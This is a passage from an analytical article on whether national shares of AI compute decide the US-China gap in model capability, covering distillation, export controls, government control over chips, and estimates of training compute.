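|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 9 months | 5 months |
| 5 to 1 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 7 to 1 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 12 to 1 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 17 to 1 | 23 months | 13 months |

The tripling is an assumption, but the table makes China look like less of an outlier than it did at first. When the frontier moves this fast, a sevenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of less than a year. The measured lag is still a little shorter than the nine months in the table, for three likely reasons.

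Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 52 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index, one point below a DeepSeek model with about 60 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). But efficiency doesn't replace scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest open-weight model so far.

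A developer anywhere can start from an open-weight model and improve it for a small part of the original cost. This helps countries with few chips even more than it helps China. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports.

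Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since autumn 2025, but lists explanations other than distillation, such as tuning models to popular tests. Distillation works best for catching up, because it requires a better model to learn from.

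### What a government can direct

The third premise is the weakest, because governments own very little AI compute. El Capitan, the American government's machine at Livermore, has about 0.2% of the world total. To use more, a government has to pay, persuade or compel companies. If chips are on its territory or owned by its companies, it has legal powers to shut down a data center or cut off a customer, but redirecting the work is much harder. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic restrict two models within 90 minutes, but no comparable order has made an American company hand over its chips for a government project.

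China's government has more power over its companies but would face technical obstacles to pooling their chips. China Daily reports that Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, said China has built a lot of computing capacity without making it work as one system. Different Chinese AI chips often need different software, so developers must adapt their models to each kind. A national project that pooled Huawei's chips, other domestic chips and smuggled Nvidia chips would get less computing power from them than their combined rating.

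Being able to rely on compute is a more modest aim than directing it. Whether a country can rely on compute depends less on its share of the world total than on who can switch the chips off, as in Europe's case.

### Building, serving and research

National share matters least for building a single model. A rough calculation shows how few chips one training run needs. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second in training, about 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers, a run on the scale of Grok 4 takes:

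5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours

All the AI compute in China at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could do this in nine days. The first phase of Stargate UAE could do it in two months. Even the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 chips could match GPT-5's estimated training compute in about 50 days if they were in one place instead of spread among many suppliers. India has no comparable model, so something other than the number of chips is holding it back. Above a minimum number of chips, a country is more likely to be limited by the need for one large site, money, skilled people and the many experiments that come before the final run.

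The number of chips matters more directly for running models. With the same model and equally good software, twice the chips can answer about twice as many questions. A country with a seventh of the compute is therefore at the greatest disadvantage when millions of people or AI agents send requests at once. But its users can also rely on foreign chips, and foreign companies can run its models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, in the 30 days to early October. It processed about 85 trillion tokens (pieces of words), not necessarily on Chinese chips.

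Compute could matter more for AI research than for either of the other uses. Frontier developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments, and both the AI and the experiments need chips. AI Futures Project models an extreme case in which AI has the same effect as multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000. In the model, progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas. If that is roughly right, a country that lacks compute can't make up for it with more people, or with more AI researchers than its chips can support.

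Research still depends on the compute of each developer rather than the national total, because rival companies don't share their results with each other. A country's share would matter most if its government merged its developers or if they shared their research. It also limits how much any one developer can grow at home.

### Whether compute is decisive

Anthropic makes the strongest case that compute matters. It argues that better methods can't substitute for chips, because finding them takes experiments that need compute, and each better method makes additional chips more valuable. It also cites Chinese executives who name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. Anthropic says China has stayed close to the United States by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, all of which the United States can obstruct. It believes the United States could secure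 a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed these routes.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and fewer Chinese buyers would leave more chips for it to rent. The promised lead is also hard to get from compute alone. If progress in methods is shared, the formula above gives a required compute ratio of 13.5 to 1 for a 12-month lead and 182 to 1 for a 24-month lead. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, Rhodium Group projects a ratio of at most 17 to 1 by 2030. The longer lead would therefore require American methods to stop spreading, which is why Anthropic also wants action against distillation.

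Rhodium Group compares the compute in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including abroad. If the American government sells China access through American cloud companies, the ratio falls from 7 to 1 in 2027 to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 in 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027, then rises to 17 to 1 or falls to 5 to 1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. On the second set of estimates in the table, this range of ratios corresponds to a Chinese lag of between 5 and 13 months.

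Sceptics can point out that Chinese models in mid-2026 were no further behind than their earlier average of seven months, even though the American compute lead appears to have grown since 2023. Catching up is easier than leading, since the leader has already shown what works. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia until November, and others also argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips faster, and that AI-run research will be another gradual step. Nvidia earns money from selling chips to China, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

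The two sides disagree most about what happens if AI begins to build its own successors with little human help. If each generation speeds up the next, a six-month lead could grow until the follower can't catch up, and the country with the most concentrated compute would probably hold that lead. If progress stays gradual and methods keep leaking, the lead will stay at six months, and how widely a country uses AI may matter more than who had the best model first.

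The new American limits on renting chips abroad, which apply to existing services from February 2027, will provide some evidence on whether compute predicts capability. If Chinese developers lose much of their rented compute and their lag grows to nearly a year, the case that it does will be stronger, although a simultaneous crackdown on distillation would make the cause hard to identify. If their lag stays at four to eight months despite that loss, the sceptics will have the better argument.
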